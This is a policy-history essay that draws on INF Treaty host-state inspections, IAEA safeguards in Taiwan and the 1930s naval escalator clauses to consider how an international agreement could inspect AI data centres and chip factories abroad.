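Each host promised to issue visas to inspectors, to approve an inspection flight within 90 minutes of hearing about it, and to get the team to the site within nine hours after the Soviets named it. The host might learn the site only an hour before the team left the airport. Inspectors had much the same immunity as diplomats.

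The host states had limited control over inspections. They could object to an inspector only because of a criminal record or a past expulsion, and the United States then had to use its own treaty right to block that person. They could also examine the team's equipment alongside the Americans, impound anything unrelated to the inspection, choose the route from the airport, and have an inspector who broke the rules struck off the list. They had no right to refuse an inspection that the Soviets had properly requested, and the agreement has no withdrawal clause.

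In return, the hosts, which had not negotiated the treaty, got some protection. They took on only the duties they had expressly accepted, and the United States remained "fully responsible" to Moscow for what happened at its bases. Washington also promised not to propose or accept any change to the inspection rules that directly affected the hosts unless they agreed, which gave them a veto over such changes even though they were not parties to the treaty.

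The host states did not have to open their own armed forces to inspection. A minister told Parliament that in Britain only the American facilities at Greenham Common and Molesworth were subject to inspection (Hansard).

### The notes with Moscow

The Soviet Union was not a party to the Brussels agreement, so the hosts also dealt with it directly. Britain did this in two letters dated 21 December 1987, which appear in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Exchange of Notes between the Government of the United Kingdom* (1991). The foreign secretary, Geoffrey Howe, offered the Soviet Union inspection rights if it undertook to comply strictly with the inspection rules on British territory. The Soviet ambassador gave that undertaking. The Soviet Union then had permission to inspect from Britain itself, and Britain could complain in its own name if the inspectors broke the rules.

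Belgium exchanged similar notes in February 1988. In its explanation to parliament in the Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Wetsontwerp houdende goedkeuring van volgende Internationale Akten* (1988), the government described Belgium as an interested third party. It wanted to make the inspections possible but stay out of any dispute over Washington and Moscow's obligations to each other. It sent the bill to parliament on 14 June, two weeks after the agreements took effect.

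In West Germany, each Soviet inspection flight also needed permission from the United States, Britain and France, which still controlled the country's airspace under rights left over from the Second World War. This was awkward because there was so little time between notice and arrival. Geiger's *Controversies Over the Double Zero Option* cites a record of the British representative saying "You are not sovereign" in response to German complaints.

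The Soviet Union made a matching agreement with East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and both host states exchanged notes with the United States. The American Society of International Law published the East German notes as *German Democratic Republic-United States* (1988).

The inspections continued even as some of these states disappeared. East Germany ceased to exist in October 1990 and the Soviet Union in December 1991. The Soviet collapse left sites open to inspection in six new states, which the United States treated as successors to the treaty. Four took an active part, and the other parties agreed that Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan, with one site each, could stay out of the inspections and meetings, according to *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, a history on the website Atomic Archive.

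The two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles by May 1991, 1,846 of them Soviet. A Russian team was still visiting Greenham Common in April 1992.

### Chancellor Kohl's promise

West Germany's 72 Pershing IA missiles did not fit this arrangement. The country's air force owned the missiles, which had a range of about 750 kilometres, but the United States kept custody of their nuclear warheads. In late April 1987 the Soviet Union demanded that the treaty cover the missiles. The Americans replied that they could not negotiate about German missiles, while the Germans replied that the warheads were American and that West Germany was not taking part in the negotiations. Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze complained that his side felt cheated.

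Shevardnadze asked the Germans in July what would help them give up the missiles "voluntarily". On 18 August the Soviet ambassador warned the West German foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, that the treaty was at risk and passed on Shevardnadze's confidential suggestion that West Germany take the initiative itself. Genscher persuaded Chancellor Helmut Kohl, who announced on 26 August that West Germany would scrap the missiles if certain conditions were met. Kohl had consulted neither the NATO allies nor the Bavarian party in his coalition, which withdrew its ministers from the cabinet for some weeks.

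A White House statement from the same day, published by the Reagan Library (1987), lists four conditions:

- The United States and the Soviet Union had to agree to eliminate their missiles worldwide.
- They had to settle the remaining verification questions to everyone's satisfaction.
- The treaty had to enter into force.
- The two sides had to actually destroy their missiles on schedule.

A promise in this form suited the Western governments better than a treaty clause because it kept allied weapons out of Soviet-American bargaining. Britain and France had their own nuclear forces, and British prime minister Margaret Thatcher feared that Moscow would ask for those next. A secret White House paper of 10 September, released in the Reagan Library's *The President* (2025), ruled out bilateral negotiation over existing programmes of cooperation with allies. Kohl's promise also required nothing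 of West Germany until the superpowers had met their own obligations, and it brought no Soviet inspectors to German air force bases.

Kohl's statement meant that the missiles would be removed without Moscow having to win the dispute over that principle. Soviet spokesman Gennadi Gerasimov welcomed the statement, Time reported, but still wanted the United States to commit itself in the treaty on the warheads.

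The negotiators met this demand with an inconspicuous paragraph in the treaty's protocol on elimination. All American and Soviet missiles had to be gone 15 days before the three-year elimination period ended. In those last 15 days, each party had to take home and destroy any re-entry vehicles (the front sections that carry the warheads) that had been released "by unilateral decision" from programmes of cooperation. The paragraph does not mention West Germany, and it obliged Washington to act only if the re-entry vehicles were released. Its timing fitted Kohl's condition that the superpowers go first.

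It is doubtful whether Kohl's promise bound West Germany in law, and no court ever had to decide. France's 1974 announcements about nuclear tests were binding because they showed an intention to be bound. Kohl's declaration was public, specific and meant to be relied on. But the Los Angeles Times' *Bonn Offers to Sweep Away Key Obstacle to Arms Pact* quoted him as saying "I would be ready to forgo upgrading our rockets and would dismantle them", which sounds more like an offer than an undertaking. In 1986 the International Court of Justice had refused to treat a remark by Mali's president as binding, partly because Mali and its neighbour could have made an agreement instead. West Germany could also have made an agreement, but had deliberately not done so.

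Kohl's government kept the promise anyway, probably because the missiles were old and useless without American warheads. The Los Angeles Times' *Bonn to Dismantle Missiles Early* reported in September 1987 that, according to Kohl's spokesman, they would be gone by the time the superpowers had eliminated their own. The last were destroyed in the autumn of 1991, a few months after the superpowers' deadline.

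The treaty also didn't cover missiles owned by Soviet allies. The United States learned only in 1990 that the Soviet Union had supplied SS-23 missiles, a type the treaty banned for the superpowers, to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. Those governments had made no declaration like Kohl's, and the last of the missiles remained until 2002.

A US official complained in 1987 that Kohl's role had set a "disturbing precedent", because Moscow might now put pressure on an American ally whenever it wanted something from Washington.

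### The end of the treaty

The treaty had no expiry date, but either party could leave on six months' notice under the usual supreme-interests clause. The United States gave notice on 2 February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

The United States accused Russia of developing and deploying a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. It said Russia tested the missile at long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles not meant for use on land, and then at short range from a mobile launcher. It said Russia used the two kinds of tests together to develop a mobile ground-launched missile with a forbidden range. NATO's members backed the finding.

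Russia denied violating the treaty. It said the missile could fly only 480 kilometres, and it displayed the missile's launch container and launcher in January 2019. It accused the United States of violating the treaty too, mainly by basing missile-defence launchers in Romania that Russia said could also fire cruise missiles. The United States replied that those launchers lacked the equipment to do so. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a land-based cruise missile from a launcher of the same family.

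Inspectors could not settle the argument because inspections had stopped in 2001, when the side agreements with the host states also lapsed.

China had never joined the treaty, and it had built a large force of missiles in the banned range. The United States and Russia invited other countries to join in 2007, but China refused to give up the core of its missile force while the two larger nuclear powers could rely on missiles launched from ships and aircraft. Admiral Harry Harris, the head of American forces in the Pacific, told Congress in 2017 that about 95% of China's missiles would have violated the treaty if China had joined. When President Trump announced in October 2018 that he intended to leave the treaty, he named China as well as Russia.

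China had broken no promise, so it was Russia's conduct that gave the United States its legal case for leaving and won over the allies, while China's build-up made the treaty look less worth saving. It is hard to tell which mattered more to Trump. The treaty had no middle option, such as a right to deploy some missiles in Asia alone, so Washington had to either accept the ban or end it everywhere.

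After the treaty ended, President Vladimir Putin said Russia would not deploy such missiles in any region until American ones appeared there. NATO dismissed the offer because it believed Russia had already deployed the 9M729. On 4 August 2025 Russia's foreign ministry announced that Russia no longer considered itself bound by this moratorium, citing American launchers sent to the Philippines and Australia and plans for missiles in Germany. The United States maintains that Russia's violation came first and that its own deployments respond to Russia and China.

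Putin's moratorium and Kohl's promise were both conditional statements made outside a treaty. Kohl's promise led to the destruction of the missiles, after which it hardly mattered whether the promise was binding. Putin, by contrast, promised only to refrain from doing something, so Russia could withdraw the promise just by announcing that it had done so.

### Consents for inspecting a data centre abroad

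Suppose the United States and China agreed to inspect each other's large AI data centres, including those abroad, and Chinese inspectors wanted to visit one that an American company runs in Malaysia. The 1987 documents suggest most of the consents they would need, although private ownership adds several that the missile bases did not require:

1. Malaysia would have to agree with the United States to admit inspectors, as the five hosts did in Brussels.
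2. Malaysia and China would have to exchange notes, so that the inspectors had Malaysia's own permission and Malaysia had China's promise to follow the rules.
3. Malaysian law would have to let foreign inspectors onto private property. The missile bases were military sites under American control, but a data centre may have a local landlord, an American operator and a separate owner for the chips.
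4. The landlord and the operator would have to open the doors and the records, because their contracts or the law required it.
5. Customers would have to accept some exposure of their data. They might include banks, hospitals or the Malaysian government itself.
6. The United States would have to license what the inspectors saw, because under American export rules showing controlled technology to a foreigner can count as exporting it.

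If American inspectors wanted to enter a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia, China would take the place that the United States had in the first step under the INF Treaty. The United States might still have a say over the chips through the conditions on their export licences.

The host states could reasonably ask for what the Europeans got in 1987: a list of named sites, a limit on inspections in any one country, a say over who the inspectors are and what they bring, and a veto over changes that affect them. The list would be hard to keep current because companies open data centres in new countries every year, whereas the INF Treaty covered bases that existed in November 1987 and largely barred new ones. An AI agreement could address this by allowing each party's companies to put large clusters only in states that had already signed the side agreement.

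### Counting launchers and checking computation

The INF inspectors could check compliance fairly easily. The treaty banned the missiles outright, so after the elimination period even one missile anywhere was a violation. Missile launchers are also large, have few other uses and stay destroyed once cut in half. The inspectors did not have to look inside warheads, because the treaty did not require either side to dismantle any.

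Inspectors could verify a limit on the number of AI chips at a site roughly as they verified the missile counts, by checking serial numbers against a declared list. A limit on what the chips do is much harder to check, because the same chips can answer customers' questions or train a forbidden model, and they look identical while doing either. Short-notice inspections would also help less, since an operator can stop a training run in seconds, whereas nine hours' notice was too short to hide a missile base.

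Inspectors would therefore need records of past computation that the operator could not alter. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would later give inspectors an account of the training run, and they would rerun parts of the training to check the results against the snapshots. This could show that the developer had described a declared run honestly, but only if every relevant chip kept such records and the inspectors knew where all the chips were.

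An AI agreement would require more of host states than the INF Treaty did. A short-notice inspection in Europe lasted 24 hours, or 32 with an extension. The treaty provided for permanent monitoring only at the gates of one missile plant in each superpower's own territory, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. An AI agreement might need equipment running all year inside buildings in a dozen countries, some of which would worry that it was being used to spy on them.

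### If a host refuses

If Italy had turned the Soviet inspectors away in 1988, the United States would still have been obliged to allow an inspection. It could have brought the missiles home, but it could not have shown the inspectors the base in Sicily without Italy's consent. Under an AI agreement, Washington and Beijing would similarly have some options if a host country refused inspectors, at least for their own companies.

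Either government could order its companies to leave a country that refused inspectors, or to stop training large models there. It could also make them hand over records kept at headquarters, which the other side could examine without entering the host state. Those records would be weaker evidence than a visit, because the company would have prepared them. The agreement could also count an uninspected site at its full capacity against the home state's limit, so that a company would gain nothing by moving to a country that kept inspectors out.

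Satellites would help a little. They can spot a large data centre and give a rough idea of its power use and cooling, but they cannot show whether it is training a model.

None of this works for a data centre that belongs to the host state or a local company. That case resembles the Pershing IAs, except that Washington does not keep custody of the chips it exports, as it did of the warheads. A government with its own cluster could make a declaration like Kohl's, promising to limit training once the United States and China had ratified an agreement and begun carrying it out. But unless it gave up the chips, it would be promising to refrain, as Putin did, and could resume training whenever it liked.

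## Binding a government that cannot sign: nuclear inspections in Taiwan

The European states that hosted American missiles could all sign a side agreement, and Malaysia could sign one for a data centre. Taiwan's government would find it much harder, because most states do not recognise it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has nevertheless inspected Taiwan for more than half a century. Its inspections and accounting, known as safeguards, check that nuclear material stays out of weapons. It works mainly under two agreements that it made with Taipei before the agency's board recognised Beijing in December 1971.

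### Losing the seat but keeping the inspectors

The government in Taipei, which calls itself the Republic of China, lost the mainland in the civil war in 1949 but kept China's seat at the UN until 25 October 1971, when General Assembly Resolution 2758 gave the seat to the People's Republic. By then the United States had stopped trying to keep Beijing out, but it worked hard to keep Taipei in as well, according to The Diplomat (2021). The IAEA's Board of Governors followed the UN on 9 December by adopting a Romanian resolution that recognised Beijing as the government representing China.

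Three days before that resolution, the agency had signed a three-way agreement with Taipei and Washington. IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972) reproduces it under the document number INFCIRC/158. Until the 1960s American inspectors had checked the nuclear supplies that the United States sent to Taiwan. The agreement continued the transfer of that job to the agency, and its main provisions fit together as follows:

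- Taipei promises not to use anything on an agreed list "to further any military purpose" (section 2).
- The agency promises to make sure of this "so far as it is able" (section 4).
- Washington's own inspection rights "will be suspended" while an item is on the list (section 6).
- If the agency can no longer vouch for an item, the item automatically comes off the list, and the agency may pass what it knows to Washington (section 7). The American rights then apply again.

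The list also expands automatically to include any facility that uses listed equipment or material, and any plutonium as soon as a listed reactor produces it. A listed item can go to another country only if acceptable safeguards will apply to it there.

An older agreement from 1969, INFCIRC/133, covered a research reactor that Taiwan bought from Canada.

After December 1971 it was unclear whether the agency could still use either agreement. Its lawyers thought both remained valid unless the board decided otherwise, according to Wilson Center's *Telegram from the Romanian Embassy in Vienna to Director Virgil Constantinescu* (1972). The Romanians believed the agency had delayed publishing INFCIRC/158 until after a board meeting to avoid a debate. If nobody objected to the published text, the agency's staff could treat the silence as permission.

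This approach worked. The agency inspected Taiwan on 23–25 October 1972. Aninoiu (1972) reported to Bucharest, in *Telegram from the Romanian Embassy in Vienna to Deputy Minister Nicolae Ecobescu*, that it did so mainly because Canada wanted its reactor checked. Canada hoped to persuade Beijing that the inspections protected China too. Aninoiu wrote in November that Beijing had flatly refused to accept any contact between the agency and Taiwan. But Beijing was not yet a member, and it did not ask its friends on the board to press the matter. Romania considered the inspection a violation of its own resolution but thought it best to wait, according to another telegram published by the Wilson Center.

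Dwight Porter, who had signed INFCIRC/158 for Washington, doubted that the agreements would win a majority if the board voted on them. Porter (1972), in *Nuclear Safeguards in ROC*, added that the United States could bring back its own inspections if the agency had to stop, but that these might not reach the Canadian reactor, which was the most likely source of plutonium. This fallback probably made a challenge less attractive to Beijing, because driving out the agency would have brought American inspectors back to most of Taiwan's nuclear sites.

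The IAEA's board eventually decided to describe relations with the authorities in "Taiwan, China" as "non-governmental", according to a footnote in the agency's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024). Taiwan has no seat or vote, and the agency leaves it out of its count of states, but inspectors can still enter Taiwan's reactors.

The inspections continued after China joined the agency in 1984, and they later expanded. In 1998 Taiwan's nuclear regulator accepted the measures of the Additional Protocol, a standard supplement to safeguards agreements that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Other governments sign a protocol, but the regulator and the agency exchanged letters instead, according to the Nuclear Safety Commission's *IAEA*. Since 1995 the regulator has also kept a nuclear expert at Taiwan's unofficial office in Vienna to deal with the agency.

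### Who stopped the weapons work

Taiwan's government came close enough to a bomb to test the arrangement. It wanted to be able to build one within a few months of a decision to do so, according to The Diplomat's *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (2019). American intelligence estimated in 1972 that the Canadian reactor could make enough plutonium for about two weapons a year. But Taiwan lacked a reprocessing plant to separate the plutonium from used fuel.

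Burr (2007), in *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*, published declassified records of three confrontations in that decade and described a fourth in 1988:

| Year | What raised the alarm | What Taipei did |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Agency inspections, and reports that Taiwan was trying to buy a reprocessing plant | Promised to do no reprocessing |
| 1977 | An unsafeguarded exit from the reactor's fuel pond, and a critical report by an American team | Suspended the reactor and closed a laboratory that could handle plutonium |
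| 1978 | Signs of secret uranium enrichment at a military institute | Denied any work on enrichment, reprocessing or heavy water |
| 1988 | A CIA informant, then an American visit that found a new shielded laboratory | Shut the reactor and renounced weapons research again |

In September 1976 Premier Chiang Ching-kuo assured the American ambassador, Leonard Unger, that work towards a reprocessing plant would stop. Within months the Americans learned that the institute running the reactor was in touch with a Dutch company about reprocessing. In the spring of 1977 they demanded that Taiwan suspend the reactor, send its plutonium to the United States and put all its nuclear activities, present and future, under its cooperation agreement with Washington. The last demand would have closed the gap Porter had noticed, because it extended American rights to the Canadian reactor. Chiang gave in, and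 most of the institute's staff were told that the reactor was down for routine maintenance.

Taiwan could hardly refuse. American companies built its power reactors, and the United States supplied the enriched fuel and had a defence treaty with Taiwan until 1980. A 1978 American law explicitly provided for cutting off nuclear exports to governments that violated safeguards. Chiang, by then president, complained that year that Washington treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate".

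The agency's inspectors deserve a good deal of credit for finding the work in the 1970s. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed* (1997) calls the agency's role vital, since Taiwan volunteered little about its plutonium facilities. The agency installed more cameras at the research reactor and checked its used fuel. But under INFCIRC/158 the board could do little about a violation beyond demanding a correction, reporting it and applying the agency's modest penalties, and it was American pressure that closed facilities.

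In 1988 the United States seems to have supplied the evidence as well. Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, deputy director of the institute, had been passing information to the CIA and left for the United States that January. Cheung's *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons* credits his intelligence with the shutdown. So routine inspection probably missed the new laboratory, or at least did not expose it in time. Inspection may still have helped indirectly. Taiwan had not separated any plutonium there, and trying to do so would have been risky while the agency was watching the fuel.

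American leverage might not have worked on a different government. Burr notes that Washington could not change the direction of India's or Pakistan's nuclear activities.

### After the last reactor

When the United States switched its recognition to Beijing on 1 January 1979, it closed its embassy in Taipei and replaced it with a nominally private body, the American Institute in Taiwan. The inspections could have lost their basis, because INFCIRC/158 lasts only as long as the American cooperation agreement. Congress prevented this with the Taiwan Relations Act, which kept existing agreements in force. INFCIRC/158 also defines the cooperation agreement to include any "new superseding agreement". The two sides' unofficial offices signed the current agreement, which dates from 2014 and rules out enrichment and reprocessing in Taiwan.

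Taiwan closed its last power reactor, the second unit at Maanshan, on 17 May 2025. In a referendum that August, most voters favoured restarting the plant, but they made up less than the quarter of the electorate required for the measure to pass.

Inspectors still have work to do because decades of used fuel, which contains plutonium, remain on the island. Taiwan can't end inspection of this fuel by leaving INFCIRC/158. Any party may leave on six months' notice, but section 33 keeps the agreement in force for plutonium already produced until the IAEA releases it. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counts 191 states with safeguards agreements in force at the end of June 2025 and adds "And Taiwan, China" in a footnote. In December 2025, Taiwan's regulator was still describing routine and unannounced inspections.

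Beijing's public position has hardly changed. *UN General Assembly Resolution 2758 Brooks No Distortion or Challenge*, an October 2025 article by the Chinese ambassador to Canada, accuses "certain forces" of distorting the resolution to win Taiwan more "diplomatic space" (Wang, 2025). The resolution does not mention Taiwan. It expelled "the representatives of Chiang Kai-shek", whom China's foreign minister called the "representatives" of the Taiwan authorities in a 2022 speech (quoted in Prospect Foundation, 2024). The Chinese government holds that the resolution settled Taiwan's status, and the United States disagrees. As a member of the agency, China has tolerated its inspections in Taiwan for more than 40 years. The inspections help keep nuclear weapons out of Taiwan, and the footnotes contain no concession about its status.

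### Reaching the chip factories

An AI treaty that monitored chip production, as at least one published draft proposes, would have to start in Taiwan. The common estimate that Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processor chips goes back to a 2021 study by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, which put 92% of the capacity for the most advanced generations in Taiwan in 2019 and the rest in South Korea. The research firm TrendForce estimated that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) took about 71% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the third quarter of 2025, but that figure includes older chips and TSMC's factories abroad. TSMC's Arizona plant began making Nvidia's Blackwell processors that year, but the wafers still had to go to Taiwan for the packaging step that joins processors to memory.

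A three-way agreement for chips could borrow much of INFCIRC/158. An AI inspectorate, the Taiwanese authorities and the United States would sign it, the last two probably through their unofficial offices. The agreement would list the factories, the packaging plants and the most important machines. Any AI chip made on a listed machine would count as listed as soon as it was made, like plutonium from a listed reactor, and could leave Taiwan only for a place where the inspectorate could keep track of it. If a party gave notice to end the agreement, it would continue to cover chips already made. This rule is important because chips remain useful for years after the factory stops reporting.

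Counting the output of advanced chip factories should be easier than finding secret plutonium work, because the factories are enormous and expensive, and few companies can run one. But TSMC would not want outsiders to see its methods or how many chips on each wafer are faulty, so the inspectors might do better to count finished chips at the packaging plants.

The inspectorate could try to avoid the question of recognition by contracting with TSMC directly. A contract would give inspectors access to the company's factories, and Beijing might find it easier to accept. But TSMC cannot stop a shipment at the border or prosecute a smuggler, so Taiwan's government would still have to pass and enforce the necessary rules.

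### What Beijing would have to tolerate

Beijing would have to let an organisation it belonged to deal regularly with Taiwanese officials, and accept a document those officials had signed. It would also have to let the United States back an agreement covering territory that China claims. The nuclear precedent is less encouraging than it looks because the IAEA already had its agreements in 1971, whereas a new AI inspectorate would have none. The nuclear inspections continued unless someone gathered the votes to stop them, but China would presumably be a founding member of the AI inspectorate and could refuse at the start.

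The 1998 letters are a better model, because the agency widened its inspections of Taiwan when China was already a member. China has also accepted Taiwan under other names. Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization in January 2002, a few weeks after China, as the "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu". The convention on tuna fishing in the western Pacific lets a "fishing entity" bind itself by a written declaration, and Taiwan has done so as Chinese Taipei. A founding AI treaty could authorise arrangements with the authorities of any place that makes advanced chips, without naming Taiwan or calling it a state.

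Beijing might prefer to accept the duties itself, on behalf of all the territory it claims. This would be useless for monitoring, since Beijing does not control the factories, and Taipei would certainly reject it. It would be more workable to offer Beijing information from inspections in Taiwan. China could then learn how many chips were going to American laboratories, which it can't reliably find out now. Taipei would also need a reason to agree, perhaps a promise of continued supplies or a guarantee that factory data would never reach the mainland's chipmakers.

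### A guarantor with its own interest

The United States was a good guarantor of nuclear inspections in Taiwan because it did not want Taiwan to have the bomb. China did not want that either, so American pressure on Taipei served both countries. With a treaty cap on chip production, the United States would be enforcing a limit on its own companies, which design and buy many of the chips that TSMC makes. If TSMC made more than the treaty allowed and the surplus went to American data centres, Washington would have a reason to overlook it. Taipei would have little reason to complain, because it depends on American protection.

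American leverage would be weaker too. In the 1970s the United States could threaten to stop nuclear exports to Taiwan with little harm to itself. Cutting TSMC off from American software and equipment would hurt Nvidia and its customers almost immediately.

Under section 7 of INFCIRC/158, the International Atomic Energy Agency may inform the United States when it loses track of an item in Taiwan. Copying this provision in an AI agreement would make the conflict of interest worse. The inspecting body should instead send the same warning to every party at once, including China.

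The Netherlands and Japan could also share the guarantee. They supply machines, parts and servicing that TSMC needs, so they could hold their own inspection rights, to take effect if the inspectorate failed. A partial precedent dates from 1980, when West Germany looked into placing its nuclear exports to Taiwan under INFCIRC/158. Burr's documents show that Washington insisted that both it and Taipei approve any additions to the list. An AI agreement would have to drop that American veto, or the other guarantors could act only when the United States agreed. Even then they would not be fully independent, since both are American allies and Washington has pressed them before to restrict sales to China. Beijing would probably want at least one guarantor from outside that group, but no such country supplies anything indispensable to TSMC.

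## Limits that lift when an outsider builds more: naval treaties and exit clauses for AI

Even with inspectors in Taiwan's chip factories, the parties to an AI agreement could face a capable state that refused to join and kept building. They would then want to exceed their own limits without breaking the agreement. Britain and the United States faced this problem with warships in the 1930s and dealt with it through escalator clauses in two treaties.

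### The clauses of 1930 and 1936

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 capped the tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines in the British, American and Japanese navies. France and Italy signed it but declined these caps, so Britain might have had to match their new ships in the Mediterranean. The New Zealand Herald's *Japan's Naval Threat* (1938) traced the first escalator clause to the French and Italian refusal.

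Under Article 21, reproduced in the archive Papers Past, any of the three governments could exceed its cap if it thought an outsider's new ships had "materially affected" its security. That government had to tell the other two how much it would add and why, but it did not need their approval or have to wait. The other two could then add a proportionate amount in the same category. The American navy secretary thought this would let the United States add heavy cruisers if Britain added light ones. A leading admiral disagreed, and nobody ever settled the question. Britain invoked the clause in 1936 to keep about 40,000 tons of old destroyers it would otherwise have had to scrap.

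By then Japan was leaving the system. In December 1934 it gave notice that it would end the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships, and in January 1936 it walked out of the next naval conference. Britain, the United States and France signed a new treaty without it that March. The new treaty did not limit the number of ships, but it capped the size of each ship and its guns. The parties also had to describe every large warship to each other at least four months before starting to build it. NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* gives the full text, which has three rules that depended on outsiders or on changed circumstances:

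- Under Article 4, battleship guns could be no larger than 14 inches. The limit would become 16 inches if any party to the Washington treaty had not accepted it by 1 April 1937 at the latest.
- Under Article 25, if an outsider authorised, built or acquired a ship over the limits, any party could exceed them for the rest of the treaty's life. It first had to state its plans and reasons, consult the others about keeping the excess small, and wait three months.
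- Article 26 covered other changes of circumstances. It had the same notice and waiting period, but a party could change only its building programme for the current year.

The treaty was to run until the end of 1942. A party at war could suspend its obligations, but no party had a general right to withdraw, so Article 25 was the main lawful way to respond to Japan in peacetime.

The gun rule was the first of the three to take effect. In an early 1937 telegram to the US embassy in Tokyo (*500.A15A5/851a*), Secretary of State Cordell Hull described a final British appeal to Japan. Britain would ask Japan to accept the 14-inch limit, which the other main naval powers had already accepted with an exception for two Soviet ships. It would also ask Japan not to build anything that would lead others to invoke the escalator clause and "bring the whole Treaty system to the ground". Japan refused, and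 the limit rose to 16 inches without anyone having to prove anything about Japanese ships.

The change helped the United States more than Britain. American designers had planned the battleship North Carolina to take either 14-inch or 16-inch guns, and they now chose the larger size. Britain had already ordered 14-inch guns for its King George V class and could not change them without a long delay. When a limit rises, a party that prepared for the rise can use the new freedom at once, possibly years before one that planned around the old limit.

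### Japan's secret battleships

Japan laid the keel of the battleship Yamato at Kure on 4 November 1937 and hid the work, according to Weapons and Warfare's *Yamato 1941 Part I* (2020). The ship would displace about 64,000 tons, against the treaty's limit of 35,000, and carry 18.1-inch guns.

Britain, the United States and France had heard reports of oversized Japanese ships but could not confirm them. On 5 February 1938 they asked Japan about its plans. The British note, printed in the Manawatu Standard's *Text of Notes* (1938), set a deadline of 20 February. Without an adequate answer by then, Britain would assume that Japan was building or had authorised ships over the limits.

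Japan refused on 12 February to give the information or to discuss limits on ship size and guns, Foreign Secretary Anthony Eden told Parliament (Hansard, *HC Deb 14 February 1938 vol 331 c1515*, 1938). It offered instead to hold talks that would start with the total size of navies. Papers Past's *Details Refused* reported Japan's complaint that the request implied it was violating treaties it had not signed. The complaint was legally reasonable, since Japan owed the three governments no information, but they needed to show only that Japan was building, not that it had broken a rule.

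American officials could not show that Japan had authorised or begun an oversized ship. Pierrepont Moffat's internal memorandum, *500.A15A5 Construction/128*, records a dispute between the navy and Norman Davis, who had led the American delegation in 1936. The navy wanted to use Article 25 on its own and free itself from the limits on every type of ship. Davis wanted to act with Britain and only for ships that the United States meant to build. He also thought that Washington could not certify a Japanese violation, and preferred Article 26. Hull (1938), in *500.A15A5 Construction/127*, agreed that there was "no completely convincing evidence", but argued that Japan's refusal to give information itself affected American security.

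The governments chose Article 25 anyway, relying on Japan's silence in place of proof. Britain's formal notice, as reported in Papers Past's *Navy Strength*, cited reports of oversized ships and Japan's refusal to deny them. Britain said it therefore had to treat the reports as substantially correct. The United States gave similar notice but also reserved the right to fit larger guns. France would not use the clause unless another European power exceeded 35,000 tons.

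The three months of consultation were mostly a negotiation between the two governments that had invoked the clause. Britain did not want to exceed 42,500 tons. In May, Hull told the American ambassador in London that the choice was between a limit of 45,000 tons and no limit (*500.A15A5 Construction/167*). On 30 June, Britain, France and the United States signed a protocol that set the limit at 45,000 tons and kept the gun limit at 16 inches. Hansard's *HC Deb 30 June 1938 vol 337 cc2130-2* (1938) records the navy minister, Duff Cooper, saying the figure was higher than Britain had wanted. Britain said it would build nothing over 40,000 tons for the time being and hoped other European navies would do the same.

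### Whether the clause saved the treaty

Britain's warning of 1937 proved too pessimistic, because the treaty system survived the use of the clause. The parties still had a common limit and still had to tell each other about new ships. Italy, which had stayed out in 1936, joined the protocol in December 1938 (UK Parliament, *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936*, 1938). The system ended only with the war. In August 1939 the British Admiralty considered which parts it could keep if war came and concluded that too little was worth saving. Britain denounced the treaties in September. The National Interest's *A New Washington Naval Conference* also argues that the interwar system was not a failure, since it lasted until war broke out.

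Still, the new limit was loose. The United States had asked for 45,000 tons because its navy wanted ships of about that size, and it designed the Iowa class to fit. The limit may have restrained the navy a little, since the next class it designed, after the treaties had collapsed, was about 60,000 tons. But the system lasted only 14 months after the protocol, too short a time to show whether the parties would have kept to the limit once they knew how large the Yamato was.

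The higher limit also spread to countries outside the dispute. Britain had separate naval treaties with Germany and the Soviet Union, and it signed a matching protocol with Germany on the same day. The US State Department's *500.A15A5 Construction/184* describes British plans for a similar one with the Soviet Union. Germany gained the right to build larger battleships because of suspicions about Japan. It was already secretly breaking the old limit with the Bismarck, and the treaties' lack of inspections made this easier.

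The clause probably made the agreement among the parties last longer. The United States was going to build larger ships anyway, and without the clause it would have had to violate the treaty or persuade the others to end it. The clause did not restrain Japan. Japanese naval circles said that American escalation would compel Japan to build bigger ships, but Japan had begun the Yamato months earlier and laid down a second ship of the class two days before the formal notices.

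### Leaving over "extraordinary events"

After 1945, arms control negotiators mostly relied on the right to withdraw. The standard clause first appeared in the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. American negotiators wanted it to mention tests by outsiders, because they expected China to test a bomb, but settled for a general reference to "extraordinary events". Later treaties copied the phrase. The clause covers an outsider's build-up, but the only remedy is to leave the whole treaty.

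The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which had limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles since 1972. President George W. Bush gave six months' notice in December 2001. He said that the treaty kept the government from protecting Americans against terrorists and "rogue-state missile attacks", according to Finke's survey of earlier treaties. The main threats he cited came from outside the treaty, rather than from Russia. President Bill Clinton had tried to amend the treaty to allow a small defence against such states, according to CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, but the talks failed. An escalator clause might have allowed this while keeping the rest of the treaty. The day after the United States left, Russia said it was no longer bound by START II, another nuclear arms treaty the two had signed.

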